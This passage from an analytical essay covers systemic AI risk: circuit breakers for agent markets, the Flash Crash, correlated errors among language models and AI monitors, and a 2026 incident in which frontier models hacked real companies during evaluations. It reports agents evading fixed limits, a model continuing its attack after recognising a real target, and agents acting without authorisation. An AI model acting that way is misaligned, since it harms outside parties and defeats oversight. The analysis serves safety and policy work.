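Unlike a rate limit, which applies all the time, a circuit breaker acts only when a measured quantity crosses a set threshold. The operator of an agent market could therefore use one to allow fast trading on ordinary days and still stop a runaway process. Tomašev and colleagues propose breakers that act in stages.

Automated monitors would track signs of risk to the whole market, including volatility, a rapid increase in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources, and the rate at which agents create new tools. The mildest responses would be local. The market would automatically raise the cost of transactions, or limit how often particular fast-moving agents, or one part of the market, could use a service. The most drastic response would pause all non-essential activity throughout the market. Analysts would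 then examine the anomaly, and full operation would resume only after they had classified it and, if necessary, contained it.

At the bank, a monitor might detect that retries had tripled in five minutes. Slowing the customer-service agent's retries would probably break the loop. The full pause would be much harder to use, because someone would have to decide whether wages count as non-essential.

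Stopping a group of agents is also harder than stopping one program, because an agent may have delegated parts of its task to other agents, which may have delegated further. Tomašev and colleagues point out that overseers need a reliable record of all the delegated work to stop it, and a safe way to restart it after a false alarm. They would give some automated overseers the power to halt agents, because people may be too slow.

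They also expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed limit, for example by spacing out their transactions. They therefore propose changing the trigger conditions and keeping them secret, much as a company does not know in advance exactly what a financial auditor will check.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures still need to be developed. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* on a workshop of thirty experts held in Valencia in March 2026. They conclude that none of the mechanisms proposed for containing cascades among agents is mature enough for confident use. Stock exchanges, however, have had circuit breakers since 1988, and their record shows what can happen when participants react to the breaker itself.

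### The Flash Crash

US share prices plunged within minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, then recovered much of the loss and closed about 3% down. In their official report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), staff of the two American market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, traced the start of the plunge to a single firm. The firm was trying to protect itself against a fall in the market, and used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

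According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This limited the program's selling only relative to the market's volume, so it could sell faster as trading grew heavier. The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45. At a fixed limit of 500 a minute, selling that many would have taken 70 minutes.

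In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied individual E-mini transactions and found that high-frequency traders, the most active intermediaries in the market, did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. This fits the complex-systems account well, since the danger came from ordinary behaviour in unusual conditions. Meanwhile, other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. By 2:45:28 p.m., according to official figures quoted in the paper, there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts, less than 1% of the level that morning.

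At that moment an automatic mechanism called stop logic halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Many investors leave standing orders to sell if the price falls to a set level, and each such sale can push the price low enough to set off the next. The IFM (2011), a financial education institute, explains that stop logic pauses the market when such orders would trade at prices outside a permitted range. During the pause traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through.

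When trading resumed, the pressure to sell had eased, more buyers had come forward and prices steadied, according to the official report, as quoted in Drum (2010). FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* adds that the original program kept selling until 2:51, by then into a rising market. The spiral ended without anyone having to find the cause or switch off the program. This is useful in a safeguard for complex systems, where the cause may take months to establish.

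It is less certain how much of the recovery was due to the pause. CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, says the pause let traders supply the orders the market needed. In testimony, the company noted that the futures stopped falling at once, while the shares, which had no such pause, kept falling. The timing is striking, but the company was defending its own mechanism, and buyers might have returned at those prices anyway.

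The New York Stock Exchange had a different mechanism, which slowed trading in volatile shares, but the other exchanges did not. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that the regulators suspected this mismatch made the disruption worse. When one exchange slows down, traders can send their orders to another that may have even fewer buyers. An agent market could have the same problem if its circuit breaker covered only some of the places where the agents do business.

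A committee advising the regulators judged that the five-second pause had worked well but worried that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The market-wide breaker then in place had not tripped during the Flash Crash. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* dates the current version to April 2013. It stops trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%.

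### When a coming halt speeds up selling

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after violent swings in its stock market the year before. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 share index would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) report in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that the index reached both limits on 4 January, the first day of the rule, hitting the second only seven minutes after the first halt. The index reached both limits again on 7 January, in a session that lasted half an hour, and the regulator suspended the rule the same day.

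Chen and colleagues explain how a breaker can contribute to such a fall. During a halt, investors cannot sell no matter what news arrives, which is especially dangerous for anyone who has borrowed money to buy shares. As the price nears the limit, these investors sell while they still can. The buyers value the shares less, so they pay less. The lower price brings the halt nearer, which gives the remaining investors more reason to sell. Traders call this pull towards the limit the magnet effect. In the paper's mathematical model, the most pessimistic investors alone set the price when the halt begins, even if they own only a small part of the wealth.

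Evidence from outside the model supports it. Vereckey describes a test on E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020 in which trading volume and price swings increased as the market approached a limit, and the swings grew faster the closer it came. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) covers shares with individual price limits. By one measure, the pull towards those limits was six times as strong when the whole market came within 3% of a halt, though this result rests on a small group of shares. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* reports that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information.

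It is still hard to tell how much of the selling the breakers caused, because frightened investors also sell faster when a falling market has no breaker. American experience suggests that a race to the next limit is possible but not inevitable. In October 1997, prices hit a second limit 24 minutes after a halt at the first. In March 2020, the market tripped the 7% limit on four days but never reached the 13% limit. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) finds that a breaker can make investors better or worse off, whereas the 2017 version found that it made them worse off.

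The choice of trigger probably matters a great deal. China's two limits were only two percentage points apart, in a market where large movements were common. Hui Chen, one of the economists, recommends wider limits in volatile markets and would like regulators to look for direct signs of disorderly trading, since a falling price may just reflect bad news. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* gives a related theoretical result, that a halt triggered by volatility weakens the magnet effect. The stop logic of 2010 was closer to this advice than China's rule was, because it responded to a chain of automatic orders in a market that had briefly run out of buyers. In 2016 many investors wanted to sell, and they still wanted to sell after the 15-minute halt.

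An AI agent trading for its owner could have the same reason to hurry if a halt would leave it with a half-finished deal. The secret limits that Tomašev and colleagues recommend might help, because agents could not tell how close a halt was. But secret limits might also make agents withdraw at the first sign of trouble, and only experiments with markets of AI agents could show which effect is stronger.

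### Circuit breakers inside an AI system

Circuit breakers are easier to use within a single AI system than in a financial market, because the system's components have no money at stake and no reason to rush to get out. In Paul and Nandy's six-component system, a breaker trips when a component fails five times in 30 seconds. For the next 30 seconds, the components that depend on it immediately receive a prepared substitute response instead of waiting for a reply. The breaker has to measure output quality as well as count error messages, because a failing AI component usually reports that it has succeeded.

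The researchers designed 23 faults, including slow replies and a hidden change to the model that indexes documents, and ran 100 trials of each fault with and without each protection. The circuit breakers cut the average number of components a failure reached from 3.8 to 0.4.

With that many trials, such a large drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of faults is a bigger concern. Paul and Nandy based both the faults and the protections on their own catalogue of known failures, so the experiment is a poor guide to failures that nobody has thought of. They also state that no single protection deals with more than 40% of the failure types. The 89% figure therefore probably describes failures that suit a circuit breaker, and the same reduction is unlikely to hold across all 23.

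The researchers acknowledge other limits. They tested one design outside live use, and larger systems, or systems that include people, may fail in other ways. Systems with three or more protections recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with only unstructured monitoring. But the researchers call the monitoring-only systems a naive baseline, because engineers commonly program systems to retry failed requests after increasing delays.

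The experiment provides very little evidence about catastrophes. A failure in this system could reach six components at most, and the likely result was a wrong or missing answer. The cascades that matter most on the complex-systems account are rare and cross between organisations, so a lower average in a small, closed system can't be used to estimate how often they would happen. It is also easy to provide a substitute for a failed document search, whereas somebody has to build a substitute for a payment network or a power grid beforehand, and it has to keep working when the main system fails.

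## Redundancy, diversity and monitoring

Redundancy means having more than one component able to do the same job, as when a bank builds a second payment network. The second network is worth its cost only if it still works when the first one fails. If both depend on the same AI model, they may well fail together.

### Common-cause failure

Suppose that each of two safeguards fails 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail together 1% of 1% of the time, or 0.01%. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from causes that disable both at once, such as a faulty update to software they share. These shared failures happen 0.1% of the time, and each safeguard also fails separately 0.9% of the time. The pair therefore fails about

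0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.11%

of the time, roughly eleven times as often as two independent safeguards would. Common-cause failures make up more than nine tenths of that total, so a third safeguard with the same weakness hardly helps. The table shows how often every safeguard fails at once if each fails 1% of the time.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two safeguards | Three safeguards |
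|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| One in a hundred | 0.020% | 0.010% |
| One in ten | 0.108% | 0.100% |

A mediocre backup can be better than a good one if it fails for different reasons than the first safeguard. If the first safeguard fails 1% of the time and the backup fails 10% of the time, independently of the first, both fail together 0.10% of the time. That is slightly better than two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time but share a tenth of their failures.

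Safeguards can also fail together without any single event that disables both, because some situations are hard for each of them. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies this point to companies that use AI models both to write software and to check it. Suppose neither model makes mistakes on nine tasks out of ten. On the remaining, harder tasks, the writer leaves a security flaw 10% of the time, and the checker misses such a flaw 10% of the time. Averaged over all tasks, each model fails 1% of the time, so anyone who assumed independence would expect flaws to get through on 0.01% of tasks. They actually get through on 0.1%. Ghanem gives the general rule:

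escape rate = (average flaw rate × average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance, 0.09% here, measures how far the two rates rise and fall together from task to task. Testers can estimate the dependence by planting flaws evenly across all tasks and comparing how often the checker misses them with how often it misses the writer's flaws. This checker misses 1% of the planted flaws but 10% of the writer's, so it is a poor choice for checking that writer.

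John Knight and Nancy Leveson found the effect before language models existed. They compared 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Companies usually try to make checks independent by giving them to separate teams or suppliers. Ghanem argues that this is no longer enough if the suppliers use models trained on much the same public text and code. He acknowledges that nobody has yet measured the effect across a whole chain of models that build, defend and attack software.

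### How often language models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another set, answered by 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

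Models from the same company agreed more. Worryingly, so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for shared developers and designs. Better models may still fail together less often. If two models each err on 10% of questions and share 40% of those errors, they fail together on 4% of questions. If both improve to a 1% error rate and share 80% of their errors, they fail together on only 0.8%. But the second model can then catch at most a fifth of the first one's errors, down from three fifths.

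The study is also relevant to using one AI system to monitor another. When Kim and colleagues had a model mark other models' answers, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

Forecasting shows how little a second opinion may add. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If n forecasters make errors of similar size with correlation r, their average is about as accurate as that of

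n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.77, or about 1.3. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a ceiling of this kind for panels of AI judges.

How much it helps to choose models from different families is unclear. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that interpret images and text, and reports an average error correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models estimated unfamiliar quantities, and those from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than those from different families. Errors across the models had a correlation of 0.83, or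 about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. In both studies, models from different families still shared much of their error.

Measuring how often pairs of models fail together can understate how often a whole group does. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times the rate expected from the correlations between pairs. Even in principle, pairwise data cannot determine how often a larger group fails together. If three safeguards each fail half the time and every pair is independent, the three might never fail together, or they might do so an eighth or a quarter of the time, depending on how the third responds to the combination of the other two.

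Chen's result rests on just 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a shared error. The estimation study checked for this by removing suspect questions, which changed the models' average error by only about 5%.

Taking a vote among models does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer and outvoted it. Some of the shortfall probably arose simply because weaker models outvoted the best one.

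Most of this evidence comes from exam-style questions with known answers, and answering these is very different from detecting a cyberattack. Given these studies, it is unsafe to assume that AI safeguards fail independently, but the results are a poor basis for estimating how often two safeguards would fail together in use.

### A shared model in finance

One fault in a model used throughout an industry can cause thousands of failures, even if individual failures are rare. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) examine this risk mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a monograph they describe as preliminary. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity.

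Suppose 1,000 banks each run an agent built on the same foundation model, the large general-purpose model that supplies its abilities. Every day, each agent has a 0.9% chance of failing on its own, and there is a 0.1% chance that a fault in the model stops them all. On an ordinary day about nine agents fail, and other banks can take over some of their work. About once every three years, all of them fail together. With 10,000 agents, the share failing on an ordinary day would vary less, but a day when all of them fail would be just as likely.

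Nagaraj and Lee measure the risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. They show that a shared model sets a floor under this loss, which adding agents built on the same model cannot lower. Dividing the agents into separate groups can stop failures spreading between groups, but lowering the floor requires preventing the underlying fault or reducing the shared dependence. Attackers also have more to gain from a flaw in a widely used model, since one attack may reach every bank that relies on it.

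The monograph goes further and claims that monitoring cannot remove the floor either. This assumes that the worst actions are irreversible and that no review can intercept them. The assumption is reasonable for some harms, but a bank can often recall a mistaken payment, and monitoring would be more useful in such cases. The numerical values are also illustrative, so they do not show how high the floor is in practice.

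Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any single foundation model before trouble starts. A second supplier is a good defence against an outage or a bad update at the first, but a weaker one against a mistaken judgement about, say, which loans are safe, because the evidence on correlated errors suggests that both models may make the same mistake.

### One contractor and four developers

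In 2026, four leading AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. All four had used the same contractor, Irregular, which assesses AI models' hacking abilities before release.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that its instructions had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. The test machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and another company. In one test, the fictional company Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

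OpenAI and Meta disclosed related incidents in early August. *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) quotes Irregular describing Meta's case as the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had reported. Google followed in September. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, in one case by guessing a password after confusing a real company with a fictional one. Digital Trends' *Meta confirms its AI hacked another company's system* notes that the Hugging Face break-in had a different cause and involved no error by Irregular.

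Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios. In one, Claude published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. The common cause of Anthropic's three incidents was the open internet connection, and the coincidence of company names explains only one of them.

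Four rival companies, each with its own models and security staff, shared a single safeguard against a dangerous test because they used the same supplier. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the episode is mainly about managing a supplier, since four independent losses of control would have revealed much more about the models. This seems right about how the models got onto the internet, but their behaviour afterwards varied more. Anthropic's older model, Claude Opus 4.7, realised that its target was real in all four of its runs and carried on attacking, while a newer research model stopped once it reached that conclusion. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. The models' own behaviour was therefore a partly separate safeguard, although Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from a few uncontrolled incidents.

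A shared supplier has one advantage in that a single repair can protect every customer. Irregular says it fixed the problem before Anthropic's disclosure and told the affected developers in late July. The public had to wait longer. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that on 7 August the company declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients. Google's confirmation came six weeks later.

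Using different contractors might not have been enough, because a common practice can cause similar failures in organisations that share no supplier. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took unauthorised actions against real people or projects in 10 of 122 test runs. The institute had deliberately given them internet access to make the test realistic.

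### Systems that adapt

Some people in the complex-systems camp doubt that redundancy and separation are the right tools. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, argues that both work poorly in adaptive systems, whose parts adjust to one another and to attempts to control them. If a city closes a street, drivers move to nearby streets, so redundant routes make traffic harder to stop. Neural networks often contain several components that do the same job, so disabling one may leave an unwanted behaviour in place. Steinhardt also doubts the value of modularity, the division of a system into parts that can fail or change separately. He notes that the US government's separate branches adapted to one another over time and found ways to extend their powers.

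Steinhardt prefers a variety of AI systems, so that if one acquires a harmful goal, others without that goal may act to stop it. He suggests training systems to have limited aims, such as pursuing a goal only up to a certain point, much as regulators limit how much risk a bank may take. He would also avoid building some systems, as biologists avoid creating certain organisms that copy themselves or evolve quickly.

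Steinhardt's argument against redundancy does not separate backups that keep a useful function running from redundancy that keeps a harmful behaviour going. Redundancy inside a neural network makes harmful behaviour harder to remove, but that is a weak reason to avoid backups such as a hospital's spare generator. The example of the US government also lacks a comparison, because a government without separate branches might have abused its power far more. In Paul and Nandy's experiment, separating the components' resources clearly limited the damage, though those components did not adapt to the separation in the way Steinhardt fears.

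Another reply is that people can learn from a system's reactions and try again. A city that widens a road and gets more traffic can introduce a toll. This approach works for many social problems but much less well for a catastrophe that permits no second attempt. Steinhardt's case for not building some systems is stronger in those cases.

Variety also has drawbacks. Steinhardt accepts that AI systems with different goals might compete in ways that produce a worse result overall. Buying models from several developers may also provide less variety than the number of brands suggests. Ghanem recommends varying the method of checking as well. At the bank, a simple rule that blocks payments above a fixed limit would not share a language model's blind spots, because it isn't derived from training data. However, it would catch only the errors it covers. The same limit applies to Ghanem's examples,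 such as mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification.

### When a safeguard adds risk

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, argues that even a backup that usually works can make a system more dangerous, because it adds parts that may interact in unexpected ways. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

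If safeguards can themselves cause accidents, adding more of them can eventually increase the risk. Suppose a plant faces one dangerous event a year. Each safeguard fails to stop it 10% of the time, independently of the others, and has a 0.5% chance each year of causing an accident itself. The plant can expect 0.105 accidents a year with one safeguard, 0.020 with two and 0.016 with three. A fourth would raise the figure to about 0.020, because it would cause more accidents than it prevented.

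Sagan also describes how redundancy may make staff less careful, because they expect someone else to catch a problem, and may lead managers to take greater risks, because they trust the backup. The open connection in Irregular's tests would fit the first pattern, since neither company had checked it thoroughly, but Anthropic's account does not establish that either was careless because it relied on the other. A developer could fall into the second pattern if adding an AI monitor leads it to release a model it would otherwise have kept back. The monitor also gives attackers another target, because it has to read material they may have written.

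People who study high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous systems for long periods without major accidents, are more optimistic. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises this work and lists redundancy among these organisations' habits, along with constant training, careful procedures and a culture of vigilance. These habits directly address Sagan's worry about complacency, but an organisation has to keep them up. The paper also describes "practical drift", in which staff gradually depart from written procedures because the shortcuts usually work. The system becomes looser in daily use, and staff are no longer ready when an emergency suddenly requires close coordination.

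They also report an attempt to reconcile this optimism with Perrow's theory. Given unlimited time, the weaknesses in several layers of protection will eventually line up, but that may take much longer than the system's working life. Sagan's objections are best read as advice about which safeguards to add and how to manage them. They are a poor argument for having only one because, as his critics would point out, a second safeguard can prevent far more accidents than it causes. His point about managers is harder to answer, since a backup that works well gives them more reason to take risks.

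### Monitoring a whole system

A common cause can stay hidden until several safeguards fail, so redundancy needs monitoring. Watching each model separately would miss a problem like the bank's loop of retries, so monitoring also requires indicators of the whole system's condition, such as the length of a queue, the share of messages that are retries, or the number of services that depend on one supplier.

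A badly chosen indicator can make a serious event very hard to find. Irregular explains that existing tools flag most of what a model legitimately does in a hacking test, because it looks like an attack. Real break-ins occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in. In 100,000 runs with ten break-ins, a monitor that caught 99% of break-ins and wrongly flagged 1% of other runs would raise about ten true alarms and 1,000 false ones. The destination of each connection would have been a better indicator than the model's behaviour, since a properly sealed test should make no connections to the internet.

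Most systems lack such a simple baseline, a normal level against which to judge changes. Irregular says that some tests need internet access to be realistic, and testers would then have to list the permitted destinations and look for any others. A bank's normal number of retries varies with the hour and changes whenever the bank adds an agent. The bank will get false alarms if it never updates its baseline, but if it updates the baseline automatically, a slow deterioration may come to look normal, as practical drift does to people inside an organisation.

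An alarm also has to come early enough, and by a route that does not depend on whatever has failed. When Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July, it found six in which Claude had gained access to real systems, the earliest in April. Two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. The company concedes that monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after the July incident, then introduced real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access before resuming. More instruments are not always better, though. Williams and Yampolskiy recall that two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island gave conflicting information and added to the operators'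 confusion.

Someone must then have the authority to act on a warning. Nobody at Knight Capital acted on the warning emails, whereas Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. Even where circuit breakers act automatically, Ghanem wants people to have the final power to halt a chain of AI models, because a shared fault may have compromised every automated check in the chain.

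This is harder to arrange when a system spans several organisations. Anthropic could stop its own tests but not Meta's or Google's. In October three US agencies published voluntary practices that define a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight without instructions to do so. Eurasia Review's article calls for organisations to report such incidents and near misses in a common format, recording the agent's task, the limit it crossed, how people contained it and what harm followed. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that contractors also record each test's configuration. A contractor that discovered a fault months later could then tell each customer whether the fault had affected their results.

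## Restricting powerful models or making society more resilient

The four developers whose models broke into real systems had all chosen the same contractor. If governments let only a few companies build powerful AI, everyone else would have no choice but to depend on them. This is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, which includes export controls on advanced chips, licences for developers, and bans on open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download, run and modify it.

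Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to put resilience first. Whether to do so is the main policy dispute between the two framings, because restriction targets models and the people who can use them, while resilience aims to protect society from a dangerous model or a failing network of ordinary ones.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust restriction

A model often cannot distinguish a marketer from a phisher, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences "downstream" of the model, where an attacker has to act in the world. Someone with a pathogen's design, for example, still has to obtain materials. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such defences to help against misaligned AI too, though that depends on whether outside safeguards can contain a system more capable than people.

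They also doubt that governments could enforce a restriction for long. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and training keeps getting cheaper, so a government trying to keep one ability scarce would have to monitor more data centres, and smaller ones, every year. In a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, from 2026, they contrast AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it has been at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent for AI. Advanced chips come closest, but chip controls do little to stop someone from using a model that is already free to download.

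Their third objection is that restriction relies on a single defence, keeping powerful models scarce. If a thief leaked a model's weights or a rival learned to train its own, society would have few other defences. If many people depended on the same few models, a single flaw could also affect them all, like the flaws that let computer worms spread through Windows machines worldwide in the 2000s. Fewer researchers would also have the deep access to models that safety research needs.

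Concern about common-cause failure supports the concentration argument less than it seems to, because more developers do not necessarily mean more variety. Models from different providers often share mistakes, and a model distilled from a rival may well inherit the rival's mistakes. Open releases do protect against a supplier going out of business or pushing out a bad update, since users keep their own copies.

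### A different route to the same policy

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the view that AI is a normal technology, like electricity, rather than from complex-systems theory. They think it may transform the economy, but over decades, because organisations change slowly and are especially slow to trust new tools where mistakes are dangerous. They also consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea. On this view, society will usually have time to notice problems and adjust.

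A complex-systems theorist can support resilience without believing any of that. Someone who expects AI agents to spread quickly through banks and power companies, and to interact in ways nobody can predict, will want backups and circuit breakers because there may be no time to adjust. If adoption took two years instead of twenty, Narayanan and Kapoor would have much less reason for calm, while the complex-systems argument for resilience would be stronger. The two camps also disagree about how bad things could get. Narayanan and Kapoor think their concerns roughly match what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk, but they doubt that such risks are existential.

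### Four groups of resilience measures

Most resilience work comes before any harm, when people prepare to limit the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures into four groups.

| Group | Examples | If AI becomes superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Broad social resilience | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Groundwork for defence and policy | Research on risks, openness from developers, technical expertise in government | Still useful |
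| Specific defences | Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, help for defenders who adopt AI | Still useful |
| Wider access and shared authority | Open model releases, AI widely available for defence, several competing regulators | Could make it harder to control |

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies. The fourth deliberately spreads powerful AI, and authority over it, among more people. This prevents dangerous concentrations of power if AI is a normal technology, but if a superintelligence is possible, it could leave nobody able to stop one. They acknowledge this and do not think a compromise between the two aims would work. They recommend pursuing the fourth group cautiously for now while preparing to change course.

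Narayanan and Kapoor's own standard for choosing policies makes this recommendation awkward. They reject calculations that multiply the probability of a catastrophe by its severity, because they think nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability. They would instead choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. The first three groups meet that standard. Open releases do not, by their own account, and neither does nonproliferation, which would do harm if AI is a normal technology. The standard therefore supports much resilience work but does not settle whether to restrict powerful models.

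Some measures in the fourth group are also much easier to reverse than others. A government can merge two regulators or end a programme that gives hospitals free AI tools, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### What resilience means for software

Internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and Narayanan and Kapoor recall that for a while fifteen-year-olds could take down major shopping sites. Software makers responded by paying people to report flaws, building safer browsers and operating systems, and getting better at sending out fixes. Governments did not restrict computers. Software makers also used automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. Fuzzers were far better than people at finding some kinds of flaw. Anyone could download them, but defenders gained more than attackers, partly because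 they had better access to the systems they were testing.

Mozilla's experience with Firefox suggests that AI could repeat this pattern. In February 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws in the browser, more than all sources together had reported in any month of 2025. Mozilla rated 14 of them highly serious. After getting access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The count does not show how many of the bugs an attacker could have used. Software makers had previously hoped only to make attacks on products like Firefox extremely expensive, but Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* now predicts that defenders can win "decisively".

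However, finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they have the fix, and attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company usually keeps detailed bug reports private for months after a fix, to protect people who update late. But Firefox's code is public, so anyone can compare the old version with the new one. Turning a fix into an attack used to take rare expertise. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, the model built working exploits from 8 of them without help. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public.

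Those tests used a model that Anthropic had not released to the public. In October, researchers at Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, did something similar with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that they gave the model a version of Firefox and the public code changes made since its release. For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built an attack that could read files on a victim's computer as soon as the victim opened a web page. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours to build and cost about $1,000. Each time, the model also found the same unpublished flaw, which it needed to escape the browser's protective layer. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it.

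The same approach failed on Chrome, even after the researchers spent about $100,000. A better model might succeed, but the failure suggests that well-built software can still greatly raise an attacker's costs. Epoch advised software makers to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and to avoid simultaneously publishing several fixes that an attacker could combine.

Mozilla can send an update to hundreds of millions of people, but most organisations have no such reach, and many struggle to install the updates they receive. Shortly after Mythos Preview was announced, the security newsletter Resilient Cyber noted that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Most of those flaws had only just come to light, so the figure is a poor guide to how long the repairs would eventually take. Still, the people who write and install repairs did not start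 working fourteen times faster in April. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and rewards for experts who find flaws in systems that technology companies do not own. A hospital would also need working backups and a way to treat patients while its computers are down.

### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA from specialist companies. To screen an order, a company compares the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, checks who the customer is, and has someone review any worrying match before making the DNA. The screening is the same whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague.

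Narayanan and Kapoor favour better screening because AI may make knowledge easier to get without supplying the materials, equipment and hands-on skill that an attack also needs. They would add tighter tracking of dangerous materials and have trusted experts try to get through the defences so that others can close any gaps they find.

Screening is also a chokepoint, though, and can fail in the same way as a restriction on models. If 19 of 20 suppliers screen their orders carefully, a determined buyer can still go to the twentieth. Screening against a list of known dangers may also miss new ones. The case for screening is that inspectors can monitor the supply of a physical product, while a downloaded model leaves no such trail. Screening is also only one of several obstacles, so an attacker who gets past it still faces the others.

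If prevention fails, resilience protects people less against biological threats than against software threats, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop, make and distribute than a software fix. A policy of limiting damage after the event must therefore be combined with much more prevention for biological threats.

### The case for extraordinary intervention

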